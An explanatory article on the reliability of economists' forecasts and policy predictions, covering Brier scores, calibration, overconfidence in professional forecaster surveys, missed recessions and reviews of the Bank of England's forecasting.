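# How reliable economists are on policy questions compared with other scientists, and how governments weigh their advice

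## What it means for a policy adviser to be reliable

Economists work more closely with government than any other social scientists. The American president has had a Council of Economic Advisers since 1946, but never a similar council of sociologists. Central banks, finance ministries and budget offices employ economists to judge where the economy is heading and how a new tax or trade agreement would affect it. People disagree about how far officials and voters should believe these economists.

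In *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?* (2006), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, observed that reporters happily repeat physicists' claim that the universe has eleven dimensions, but look for someone to contradict economists who say that a minimum wage raises unemployment. He saw the same pattern among students, who took physics on trust but arrived with firm and mistaken views about the social world. Hanson tentatively suggested that people want to believe certain things about society whether or not they are true. Distrusting foreigners, for instance, makes a person look loyal to their own side. His colleague Bryan Caplan described the contrast in *Difference in Deference* as "abject deference" to physicists and "stubborn defiance" of economists.

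Hanson later asked why people should accept physicists' judgement but form their own opinions on economic policy. In *Trusting Experts* (2011), the physicist Sean Carroll answered that natural scientists have made many dependable discoveries that no outsider would have guessed, while social scientists mostly discuss matters that people already know something about. Natural scientists also agree on the basics of their fields, whereas economists argue over whether a tax cut raises or lowers revenue, so lay people feel entitled to decide for themselves. Carroll added that politics influences the judgement of social scientists, including experts. He did not mean this as an insult, since he thought physicists know so much because physics is the easiest subject. But he argued that trust follows a long and visible record of success, and that economists who want more trust should show such a record.

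That is a decent reason for deference to differ between fields. It doesn't settle how much to believe a given economist, because agreement and surprising discoveries are only signs that a profession is right. Hanson's own example shows that these signs can be weak evidence for a particular claim. Nobody has confirmed that the universe has eleven dimensions, so reporters' trust in that claim rests on physicists' record on other questions. Carroll had partly conceded this in an earlier reply, *Economics vs. Physics Love-Off* (2006), where he blames physicists for not making clear which of their ideas are speculative.

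A policy adviser is reliable to the extent that their predictions, and their confidence in those predictions, match events. To judge this, a government needs to know how often things happen when the adviser says they probably will.

### Forecasts, policy predictions and recommendations

Economists give governments three kinds of advice, and only the simplest is easy to check. That kind is the unconditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen, such as 3 per cent inflation next year. Anyone can compare it with the actual figure when the year is over.

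A policy prediction is a claim about what difference a policy will make compared with not adopting it. Waiting to see what happens doesn't help much in checking the prediction, because a country either adopts the policy or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

The American stimulus of 2009 shows why it is hard to judge an adviser's reliability from outcomes. That January, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, advisers to the incoming Obama administration, estimated that a package of about $775 billion would leave unemployment at the end of 2010 1.8 percentage points lower than it would be without one. A year later unemployment stood at 10 per cent, and House Republicans published *As Romer/Bernstein Report Reaches Its First Birthday* (2010), which called the stimulus a failure. But unemployment depended on the depth of the recession as well as the effect of the stimulus,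 and forecasters had badly misjudged the recession. Even the Federal Reserve's staff, in December 2008, expected unemployment to peak at 8.2 per cent, according to a post from Equitable Growth, a Washington research centre. The 10 per cent figure is therefore consistent with Romer and Bernstein having been wrong about the level of unemployment but right about the difference the stimulus made, and also with their having been wrong about both.

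The Congressional Budget Office, which produces economic estimates for Congress, tried to measure the law's effect in its *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act*. It compared the economy with its own estimate of what would have happened without the law, and put the gain in output for the last quarter of 2009 at between about 1.5 and 3.5 per cent. That is a wide range for a quarter that had already ended. A paper from Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2009) had complained at the outset that the Romer and Bernstein analysis offered no useful standard for judging the results, and that complaint was fair.

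Britain's departure from the European Union raises the same difficulty over a longer period. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official British forecaster, put the long-run cost at about 4 per cent of GDP compared with staying in. According to a Federal Trust survey, *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025), this figure is an average of outside forecasts that varied widely. Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same title, estimated the loss at 6 to 8 per cent by the end of 2025. They concluded that the forecasters had done fairly well in the early years but underestimated the damage over the decade.

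That verdict depends on an estimate of how Britain would have fared had it stayed in the EU. *Measuring Brexit's Economic Toll on the United Kingdom* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes the two methods Bloom and colleagues used. One compares Britain with other countries. The other compares British firms that depended heavily on the EU with firms that did not, and it gives a smaller loss. The first method also depends on which countries are chosen. The Miami Herald reported in a June 2026 round-up of estimates that the United States makes up 61 per cent of one "synthetic" Britain used in these calculations, so anyone who doubts that Britain would have kept pace with America will expect the true loss to be smaller. The economist Julian Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, objects to the employment estimate. He argues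 that because unemployment has averaged little more than 4 per cent since 2016, employment could have been 4 per cent higher only if an implausible number of people outside the workforce had taken jobs. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that the forecasters were too cautious, but that may not be so if Jessop is right.

A government can sometimes set up a comparison in advance by offering a programme to randomly chosen people and not to others. It can't do that with a national stimulus or membership of a trading bloc.

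A recommendation is even harder to score, because it includes a judgement about what is worth having. Hanson ran into this problem within days of the first post, when many readers took its remark about the minimum wage to mean that raising it would be bad. In a follow-up, *Math Zero vs. Political Zero*, Hanson explained that the remark was about the average economist's estimate of the long-run effect on employment, all else equal. Someone can accept that a higher minimum wage destroys some jobs and still favour it because they think better pay for everyone else outweighs the loss.

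The public's defiance looks less unreasonable when a policy question involves values. John Rapley, a political economist quoted in *Physics envy of economists* (2019), compares two questions: whether it is good or bad that professional athletes earn 400 times what nurses do, and whether string theory is a dead end. Most people have an answer to the first and no opinion on the second. But answering the first takes a value judgment, not a prediction, and a doctorate in economics confers no special authority to make it. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* makes a similar distinction in its background discussion: people might defer to experts on how to trade efficiently with a foreign country, but not on whether to trade with it. In a 1921 passage reprinted in the blog post *Hanson, Caplan, & Knight* (2006), the economist Frank Knight made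 the related point that voters control economic policy but not engineering, so it matters far more that they hold correct ideas about economic policy.

Checking a policy recommendation requires separating its predictions from its value judgments. Advice to cut a tariff, for example, includes predictions about prices and jobs, which can be compared with what later happens. It also depends on how much weight the adviser gives to cheaper goods against closed factories, and that weighting can't be scored for accuracy.

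### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

An adviser who gives numerical probabilities can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If an adviser is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the events they call 70 per cent likely happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored experts on both in a long study of political judgement, which Collins summarises in *Expert Political judgment*.

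Good calibration alone is poor evidence of expertise. An adviser can be well calibrated without being able to tell one case from another. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100 per cent before each wet day and 0 per cent before each dry one, while another says 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Mathematicians have also known since the 1990s that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can follow a mechanical procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does.

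The usual remedy is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Brier's original version ran from 0 to 2, but the modern version for yes-or-no events halves the score, so it runs from 0 to 1.

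If six out of ten policies succeed, an adviser who says "90 per cent" every time has a squared gap of 0.01 on each of the six successes and 0.81 on each of the four failures, for an average of 0.33. An adviser who says "60 per cent" every time has squared gaps of 0.16 and 0.36, which average 0.24. The second adviser has the better score, but neither can tell a good policy from a bad one, so neither gives a minister a reason to pick one of the ten over another.

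Foster and Hart show that the Brier score is the sum of two parts, calibration and refinement. Calibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, and refinement measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases that got the same forecast. The refinement part is 0.24 for both advisers, since each gave all ten policies the same probability. The first adviser's calibration part adds 0.09, for saying 90 percent when the actual frequency was 60 percent.

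Two more advisers both sort the policies into the same two groups of five. Four policies in the first group succeed, and two in the second.

| What the adviser says | Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every policy | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 60% for every policy | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% for the first group, 40% for the second | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 100% for the first group, 0% for the second | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

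The last adviser is very overconfident and scores worse than the one who says 60 per cent to everything. But a minister who adopted only the policies this adviser backed would succeed 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a minister who adopted every policy. With enough past cases, the minister can also correct for the overconfidence by reading "100 per cent" as "80 per cent". Foster and Hart prove that a version of this correction works as the forecasts come in, replacing each forecast with the past success rate for forecasts of that same number. No such correction can help a minister choose between policies if the adviser gives them all the same forecast. The practical difficulty is getting enough past cases, since a finance minister may see one adviser's views on a dozen policies, most of which never get a clear result.

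Overprecision, which is closely related to this overconfidence, means being too sure that one's estimate is close to the truth. An economist who is 90 per cent confident that growth will be between 1.8 and 2.2 per cent is overprecise if growth falls outside such ranges half the time, even if the estimates are right on average. Brier thought that the score would cure this habit. Forecasters who gave only probabilities of zero or one without the skill to justify them would soon learn that they were fooling only themselves, provided someone scored their forecasts.

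### Benchmarks and unequal difficulty

A score of 0.24 means little unless it is compared with the score of a benchmark model, a simple rule such as "no change from last year" that anyone could apply without special insight. A forecaster's skill is the improvement over that benchmark. For example, a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) working group's guide to checking forecasts uses an invented year of daily rain forecasts, 83 per cent of which are correct. It rained on only 105 of the 365 days, so someone who forecast "no rain" every day would have been right 71 per cent of the time.

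Brier made the same comparison with ten real forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so the best constant forecast was 30 per cent, which scores 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecaster did better, scoring about 0.095. For the advisers above, the benchmark is "60 per cent every time", and the one who says 80 and 40 beats it by about a sixth. This benchmark slightly overstates how well a constant forecast would do in practice, since nobody knows in advance that six of the ten will succeed.

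Benchmarks matter even more when comparing professions, because some professions get easier questions. If an event happens a fraction b of the time, a forecaster who knows only that frequency has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty. Two experts who know nothing beyond these frequencies can therefore have scores that differ by a factor of about five, only because they answer different questions.

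An average score can mislead when a test mixes different kinds of questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, consider a test with fifty toss-up questions and fifty about rare events, where a lower score is better. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the toss-ups scores about 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the toss-ups scores about 0.10, and so looks better. A government worried about financial crises might well prefer the first.

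Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their average score by skipping uncertain ones. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that someone with an average of 0.16 should decline every question with a true probability between 20 and 80 per cent, even when they know that probability exactly. Answering would be honest and informative, but would on average make their score worse. Economists who advise governments can't easily decline to say whether there will be a recession.

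Researchers can adjust forecasting scores for the difficulty of the questions. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecaster with others who answered the same question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a Brier score that subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty and adds back the average difficulty. If the average difficulty is 0.15, an expert who scores 0.20 on a question with a difficulty of 0.25 gets an adjusted score of 0.10, while an expert who scores 0.10 on a question with a difficulty of 0.05 gets 0.20. Lower Brier scores are better, so the adjustment reverses the two experts' ranking.

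These methods work well when many people answer the same or overlapping questions, which economists and physicists almost never do. When a physicist predicts an eclipse to the second and an economist misses a recession, that shows little about who judges evidence better. It mostly shows that eclipses are easier to predict than recessions, which is Carroll's point about physics being easy. Measuring each profession against its own benchmark helps, but a benchmark such as a simple rule may leave plenty of room for improvement in one field and almost none in another. The clearest comparison comes from asking both groups the same questions.

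### Being heard and being right

Hanson complained that people don't believe economists, but some of the replies in 2006 were about whether economists are quoted or have influence. Ezra Klein, in The American Prospect, was baffled that an economist should feel ill-treated, and asked when a major newspaper had last quoted a sociologist on a serious matter of public policy. Carroll, in his first reply, made the stronger claim that economists have a huge amount of influence over actual policy, while physicists get little beyond admiration. Economists could be disbelieved, widely quoted and influential all at once, and none of this would show how often they are right.

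Presence is how often a profession testifies, gets cited or holds office, while influence is a change in a decision that would not have happened without the advice. A president who has already decided to cut taxes can appoint an economist who likes tax cuts, and who then has a lot of presence but perhaps no influence. An official who talks a minister out of a bad idea has influence but leaves hardly any trace of it. Influence is hard to measure because nobody sees what the minister would have done without the adviser. Policy predictions are hard to score for the same reason, since nobody sees what would have happened under a different policy.

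Governments may even favour less reliable advisers. A 2006 post on Econlib, an economics website, notes that studies have found overconfidence among many kinds of experts, including economists, doctors, physicists and CIA analysts. It also suggests that reporters, like President Truman, want a one-handed economist, meaning one who can't add "on the other hand". If ministers share that preference, they will invite an adviser who claims to be 90 per cent sure of everything more often than one who claims to be 60 per cent sure.

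## How accurate forecasts of the economy have been

A minister who prefers confident economists can check how often they have been right. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll in which economists estimate the probability of various outcomes. Its records go back to 1968. Other researchers have collected growth forecasts for dozens of countries, and the Bank of England now publishes reviews of its own forecasting errors.

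### How economists make a forecast

Most official forecasts combine statistics, economic theory and judgement. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) describes how the Bank does this. For the first two quarters, its staff rely on statistical models that extend recent patterns in prices, business surveys and official data. For later quarters, up to three years ahead, they use COMPASS, a set of equations describing how households and firms respond to interest rates and to one another. Smaller models add detail on variables such as wages and unemployment. Staff and the committee that sets interest rates then adjust the results where they think the models have missed something.

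Forecasters also have to work out where the economy is now. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) points out that official figures arrive late and that statisticians keep revising them, especially GDP, so a forecaster may start from a wrong estimate.

The Bank forecasts what will happen if certain assumptions hold, including that the government keeps to its announced tax and spending plans and that interest rates follow the path financial markets expect. These assumptions can be poor. In 2010 and 2011, for example, markets expected rate rises that did not happen.

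Forecasters then revise their numbers as news comes in. Jacobs (2026), in *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, found that news about the unemployment rate and the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills matters most to short-term forecasts in the Philadelphia survey.

### How sure forecasters are, and how often they are right

About 40 forecasters anonymously answer the Philadelphia Fed's survey each quarter (Clements, Rich and Tracy, *Surveys of Professionals*, 2022). They give a single best estimate for growth, inflation and other variables. For some of these, the survey also lists ranges, such as 0 to 1 per cent and 1 to 2 per cent, and asks each forecaster to divide 100 per cent of probability among them. In May 2024, the forecasters gave, on average, a 40 per cent probability that one measure of that year's inflation would be between 2.5 and 2.9 per cent, according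 to Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed (*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?*, Liberty Street Economics, 2024).

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, checked 16,559 of these forecasts in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*. On average, forecasters gave a 53 per cent probability to the range they thought most likely, but the actual figure fell inside that range only 23 per cent of the time. Even when they were 100 per cent confident, they were right only two-thirds of the time, The Irish Times reported. According to *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), a summary of the research, the forecasters showed little optimistic bias, and the researchers split the data in two and gave priority to results that appeared in both halves.

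The gap between forecasters' confidence and their accuracy depends partly on the width of the ranges. Suppose a forecaster thinks their typical error is about 0.7 percentage points when it is really about 1.7, and that errors follow a bell curve. These figures are chosen to match the Berkeley averages. If the ranges are one point wide and the best guess is in the middle of one, the forecaster gives that range a 53 per cent chance and is right 23 per cent of the time. With half-point ranges, the same forecaster would say 28 per cent and be right 12 per cent of the time. With two-point ranges, they would say 85 per cent and be right 44 per cent of the time. The same overconfidence can therefore produce a gap of about 16 points or about 40. But narrow ranges can't explain the gap away, because a well-calibrated forecaster would lower their stated confidence to match their lower accuracy and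 show no gap at any width.

Many of the 16,559 forecasts cover the same years, so their errors are not independent. When a pandemic arrives, forty people predicting that year's growth will all be wrong, and a few such years can account for a good part of the gap.

Del Negro, Federico Bassetti and Roberto Casarin studied how well forecasters judge their own uncertainty at different horizons, using growth and inflation forecasts from 1982 to 2022. They used each forecaster's probabilities to calculate a variance, which measures how widely the forecaster thought the outcome might vary, and divided the squared forecast error by it. This ratio averages one if forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly. For forecasts between one and two years ahead, it was between two and four for both growth and inflation. Taking the square root, errors were roughly 1.4 to 2 times as large as forecasters had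 allowed for. The ratio was below one for forecasts less than a year ahead, so these were slightly more accurate than forecasters expected.

These estimates are imprecise. For growth, the ratio is clearly above one only at horizons of more than six quarters. For inflation, the 90 per cent interval includes one at every horizon, so forecasters may have been well calibrated. Still, Clements (2012), in *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty*, had already found the same pattern of overconfidence at horizons of a year or more and underconfidence at shorter ones.

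The Berkeley data show an expected error of 0.7 points and an actual error of 1.7, so the squared error was about six times what forecasters expected. That ratio is higher than Del Negro reports at any horizon in the New York analysis. Part of the difference may come from the 1970s, which only the Berkeley data include, and part from the method, since Del Negro found that results at long horizons depend heavily on how ranges are converted into a variance. The New York analysis is more useful to a government because it reports results by horizon, and a finance ministry needs to know whether to discount a forecast for this winter or one for the year after next.

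The Philadelphia survey also asks for the probability that GDP will fall in each of the next few quarters. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) finds that the panel's average answers from 1968 to 2019 were reasonably calibrated at every horizon. The panel could still tell two quarters ahead when a fall was more likely, but its four-quarter forecasts were no better than quoting the historical frequency of falls every time.

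### Who sees a recession coming

The international record is much the same. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) collected growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which output fell, and counted 153, about 12 per cent of cases. They checked whether the average private forecast and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast had shown output falling.

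| When the forecast was made | Recessions foreseen by private forecasters (of 153) | Recessions foreseen by the IMF (of 153) | False alarms, private | Average overestimate of growth in recession years, private (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 17 | 18 | 4.8 |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 81 | 27 | 2.0 |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 113 | 33 | 0.4 |

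With three months of the year to go, private forecasters were still predicting growth in 35 of the 153 cases. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported a similar count by the economist Andrew Brigden, who found that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead. He did credit the IMF teams covering Equatorial Guinea, Papua New Guinea and Nauru.

The figure of 5 in 153 makes forecasters look slightly worse than they are. The forecasts are single best estimates of growth, and a forecaster who sees a 30 per cent chance of recession will usually still predict growth above zero. Selecting the recession years afterwards also guarantees that the errors look large. But the Philadelphia panel gave explicit probabilities and still couldn't identify recessions a year ahead.

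The few early warnings of recession had some value. Of the 13 recessions that private forecasters predicted in April of the year before, 5 happened. That is 38 per cent, about three times the usual frequency of recessions, though 13 predictions is a small sample.

Around the middle of the year before a recession, forecasters start to lower their forecasts below those for ordinary years, but they do so in small steps. If they made full use of each piece of news, nobody could predict the next revision from the last one. But one cut tends to follow another, which suggests that forecasters respond only partly to news when it arrives. The economist William Nordhaus suggested in 1987 that forecasters are reluctant to absorb news, good or bad. An and colleagues found that forecasters also miss booms, with forecasts still about 1.5 points too low in December of a boom year.

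The record seems to have improved. Before the financial crisis, private forecasters had recognised 25 of 70 recessions by April of the recession year, compared with 59 of 83 from the crisis onwards. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because nearly 50 countries were in recession in 2009, according to Ahir and Loungani's *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, and the downturn was already obvious by April of that year.

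### Three misses: 2008, 2021–22 and 2023

In January 2008, private forecasters expected the American economy to grow by about 3 per cent in 2009, but it shrank by about 3 per cent. The recession had already begun in December 2007, although the committee that dates American recessions didn't announce this until a year later. The average forecast for 2009 fell from plus 3 to minus 3 per cent over two years, as slowly as An and colleagues describe.

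Central banks' forecasts missed the inflation of 2021–22 by even more. British inflation peaked at 11.1 per cent in late 2022, which the Bank of England says was more than 8 percentage points above its mid-2021 forecasts. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* attributes the error to an early assumption that the spike would be temporary. The Bank probably relied too heavily on households and businesses continuing to expect low inflation. It then overestimated inflation for the last quarter of 2022, predicting 13.1 per cent only one quarter ahead, when the actual average was 10.8 per cent. After that, its medium-term forecasts for inflation and wages were repeatedly too low again.

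Forecasters made the opposite mistake to 2008 when they expected an American recession in 2023. In the Wall Street Journal's October 2022 survey, economists gave an average probability of 63 per cent to a recession within twelve months. None came, and in 2023 the economy grew by more than 2 per cent and unemployment stayed below 4 per cent. A single case can't show that 63 per cent was wrong, since events with that probability fail to happen 37 times in 100. But the forecast's Brier score was 0.40 (lower is better), while a forecast of 12 per cent, the frequency of recessions in An and colleagues' data, would have scored 0.01.

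The former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers had warned of something worse. He calculated that getting inflation under control would take two years of unemployment at 7.5 per cent, five years at 6 per cent or one year at 10 per cent. He used standard estimates of how much unemployment it takes to lower inflation by a percentage point, and each option adds up to the same amount of unemployment above 5 per cent. Inflation fell from about 9 per cent in mid-2022 to about 3 per cent a year later with no such rise in unemployment. *Can economists get anything right?*, a post defending the profession, points out that nobody in the Philadelphia survey expected anything as bad as Summers did. That's a fair point about unemployment, but it doesn't defend the economists who put the odds of a recession at 63 per cent.

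Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists polled in December 2026 most often expected the next American recession to start in 2029 or later, with a collapse in AI-related spending as the likely cause. Economists' forecasting record suggests giving some weight to their predictions for the next two quarters but very little to those for 2028.

### Official forecasts against simple rules

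Coroneo compared the Bank of England's inflation forecasts with two benchmark models. One predicts that inflation will stay where it is. The other, an autoregression, predicts inflation from its own recent values. The table gives the average size of the error, in percentage points.

| Quarters ahead | Bank, 2014–18 | No change, 2014–18 | Autoregression, 2014–18 | Bank, 2019–23 | No change, 2019–23 | Autoregression, 2019–23 |
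|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 2.39 | 3.09 | 2.80 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 2.03 | 1.34 | 3.06 | 3.57 | 3.04 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 2.23 | 1.35 | 3.06 | 3.56 | 2.93 |

The Bank's errors in forecasting a year ahead nearly tripled after 2018, but its forecasts were still more accurate than those from both rules. At two and three years ahead, the autoregression was as accurate as the Bank or slightly more accurate in the later period. Each half of the data covers only 20 quarters, and whether the Bank's lead is statistically significant often depends on how heavily the test weights large errors.

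Coroneo also found that the Bank was about as accurate as the roughly 30 outside forecasters whom the British Treasury surveys. The Bank did clearly better only when forecasting four quarters ahead, on a test that penalises overprediction more heavily than underprediction. Their accuracy may be similar partly because they share an assumption about interest rates.

In its own 2026 evaluation, the Bank also found that none of the alternatives it tried would have beaten its forecasts over the past decade. But it found that it had predicted too much unemployment since 2015, and that its wage forecasts showed signs of bias both before and after the pandemic.

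Coroneo's comparison leaves out an even simpler rule, which is to forecast 2 per cent inflation every time. The Bank's longer-term forecasts stay close to its 2 per cent target, so they look skilful as long as inflation stays near the target, as it mostly did before 2021.

The Federal Reserve has the same habit. *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless* (Steil and Schuster, 2026) shows that its policymakers' median inflation projections two and three years ahead are almost always very close to the Fed's 2 per cent target. Each policymaker assumes the interest rates they think appropriate, so a projection of 2 per cent is closer to a statement of intent than a forecast. Steil and Schuster add that these policymakers have been systematically less accurate on inflation than private forecasters. Older research that Coroneo cites found that the Fed forecast inflation better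 than the market, but a 2024 study attributed that advantage to the Fed knowing its own intentions.

The IMF's forecasts are about as accurate as the private sector's, and miss the same recessions. The Congressional Budget Office has repeatedly found that its errors are similar in size to those of the White House and private forecasters. For most of its existence, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility expected productivity growth to recover more than it did. In November 2025 it cut its medium-term assumption for productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent a year.

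Matching other forecasters is weak evidence of accuracy when they all make the same mistakes. *Predicting Inflation* (2010) found that, beyond the current quarter, the panel in the American survey did better than the rule that inflation will stay at its latest value. The panel did no better than an equally crude rule based on several recent inflation figures.

### The Bernanke review

In July 2023 the Bank of England's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) made 12 recommendations. Bernanke later told a UK parliamentary committee that they were more extensive than he had expected.

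Bernanke found the Bank's errors barely distinguishable from those of outside forecasters. He mostly criticised how the Bank used and explained its forecasts. He recommended that staff record their judgemental adjustments, so that they could later see which ones helped, and that they identify and explain large errors. He also wanted the Bank to give less prominence to its central forecast, which is based on market expectations of interest rates, and to publish alternative scenarios showing what it would do if, say, energy prices rose again.

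He also recommended scrapping the fan chart, which shows the forecast with shaded bands for the range of likely outcomes. He thought it had weak foundations and that the public paid it little attention. Coroneo disagrees, arguing that scenarios and probabilities serve different purposes and that the Bank should use both. Publishing probabilities also makes a central bank's overconfidence easier to detect, because anyone can check whether 30 per cent of outcomes fell inside a band marked 30 per cent, whereas a scenario without a probability cannot be scored.

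The Bank of England accepted the general direction. In her first speech as deputy governor for monetary policy, *Managing the present, shaping the future*, Lombardelli promised a large reform programme that would make scenarios more central to policymaking. The published forecast is now a baseline that a majority of committee members consider reasonable, rather than the committee's "best collective judgement". The January 2026 evaluation was also a response to Bernanke. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* set out a central projection together with risks and simulations of different policies. The committee still split 5–4 at that meeting over whether to hold interest rates, despite the shared baseline. In *Evolving UK monetary policy in an evolving world*, the Bank's chief economist, Huw Pill, called improving the process a "wicked problem", one that nobody ever completely solves.

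### Whether forecasters could have done better

Forecasters often reply that nobody could have foreseen the shocks that ruined their forecasts, and there is some truth in this. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 year-ahead outlooks and found that only 16 per cent had named the event that later moved markets. Bernanke thought the Bank's unusually large errors were probably inevitable in the circumstances.

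The Bank's staff tested this excuse by working out what they would have forecast had they known about some of the shocks in advance. The rise in energy prices explains about half of the error at the peak of inflation, and other global factors explain most of the rest. But the shocks can't fully account for how long inflation stayed high afterwards. Some of that probably came from workers and firms raising wages and prices in response to earlier inflation, which economists' models are supposed to capture.

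Surprises are a weaker excuse for poor forecasts of recessions. An and colleagues found that the forecasts were about as bad when they excluded recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis. Surprises also don't explain why forecasters are slow to respond to news they already have. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, found that members of the Philadelphia panel put too much weight on their private information and mostly underreact to public news. Fair Observer's *How to Fix Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025) describes how economists at the Wharton School used recent GDP growth and the Treasury bill rate to correct professional forecasts. If these public figures improve a forecast, the forecaster didn't make full use of them.

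*Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* concludes that they do not, because the economy changes in ways that nobody can foresee and forecasters' mistakes change with it. A correction that would have worked in the 1990s might therefore do harm now. This partly excuses forecasters, because it makes their mistakes harder to fix, but it doesn't excuse overconfidence. Forecasters who know that bad surprises happen can give wider ranges. Yet Del Negro found that their stated uncertainty about next year's inflation did not rise dramatically between 2020 and 2022, even though most of them were sharply raising their inflation forecasts.

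Forecasts can also turn out wrong because policymakers act on them, but this doesn't explain most of the errors in predicting recessions. If a central bank cuts interest rates because its economists predict a recession, it may prevent the recession and make the forecast look like a false alarm. Yet in forecasts made in April of the year before, private forecasters raised only 8 false alarms and missed 148 recessions. Policy changes don't explain the mistaken forecasts of a recession in 2023 well either, since the Federal Reserve kept raising interest rates until July of that year. In Britain, interest rates rose further than the Bank of England had assumed, which held inflation down. If rates had risen only as far as it assumed, the Bank would have underestimated inflation by even more.

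The Bank assumes that the government will do what it has announced. This helps to explain the Bank's overestimate for the end of 2022, because the government stepped in to limit household energy bills after the August forecast.

Forecasts can also push policy in the wrong direction. Steil argues that when Federal Reserve officials publish forecasts of their own interest rate decisions, they are tempted to vote for what they predicted even after newer data have discredited it. He therefore supports the new chair Kevin Warsh's decision to stop giving such guidance. Using IMF forecasts, Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, found that recessions and budget problems later became more likely in countries that had expected too much growth. A government that expects rapid growth can easily borrow against tax revenue it never receives.

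## How well economists predict what a policy will do

An economist who can't foresee recessions might still be good at predicting what a policy will do. The two kinds of prediction have different uses. A good growth forecast helps a minister with the budget, because it shows roughly how much tax will come in, but it doesn't help the minister judge how many jobs would be lost if the minimum wage rose. Doctors, similarly, can rarely tell when a healthy person will have a heart attack, but they know fairly well how much a given drug lowers the risk.

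Governments often ask what a reform will do when nobody has run a relevant experiment. Vivalt (2019), in *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice*, proposed testing the experts who answer such questions by collecting their predictions of study results before those results are known. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets a programme, and the outcomes of those who don't get it show what would have happened without it. Forecasters read a description of the trial and predict the effect, and the researchers later compare these predictions with the result. Part of any gap is due to error in the trial's result, because a trial of a few hundred people measures the effect imprecisely.

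### Predictions collected before the results

Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Stefano DellaVigna of Berkeley set up the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post their unfinished studies and anyone with an account can predict the results. By mid-2026 it held about 76,000 predictions on 150 studies.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses the first 100 projects on the platform, posted between 2020 and 2024. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts for these projects. Results were available for 66 of the projects, which account for about 34,000 of the forecasts. To make errors about different outcomes, such as school attendance and income, comparable, the platform divides each error by the outcome's standard deviation, which measures how much the outcome varies from person to person. If exam marks follow a bell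 curve, a gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves an average pupil ahead of about four more classmates in every hundred.

On average, the forecasters overestimated the programmes' effects, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large and which small. A ministry can correct for this error, so the forecasts are still useful. If past forecasts have been one and a half times as large as the true effects, and the same people expect a scheme to raise employment by 6 percentage points, the ministry should plan for 4. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend scaling forecasts down in this way and giving more weight to people who have done well before, and some people did consistently well across studies.

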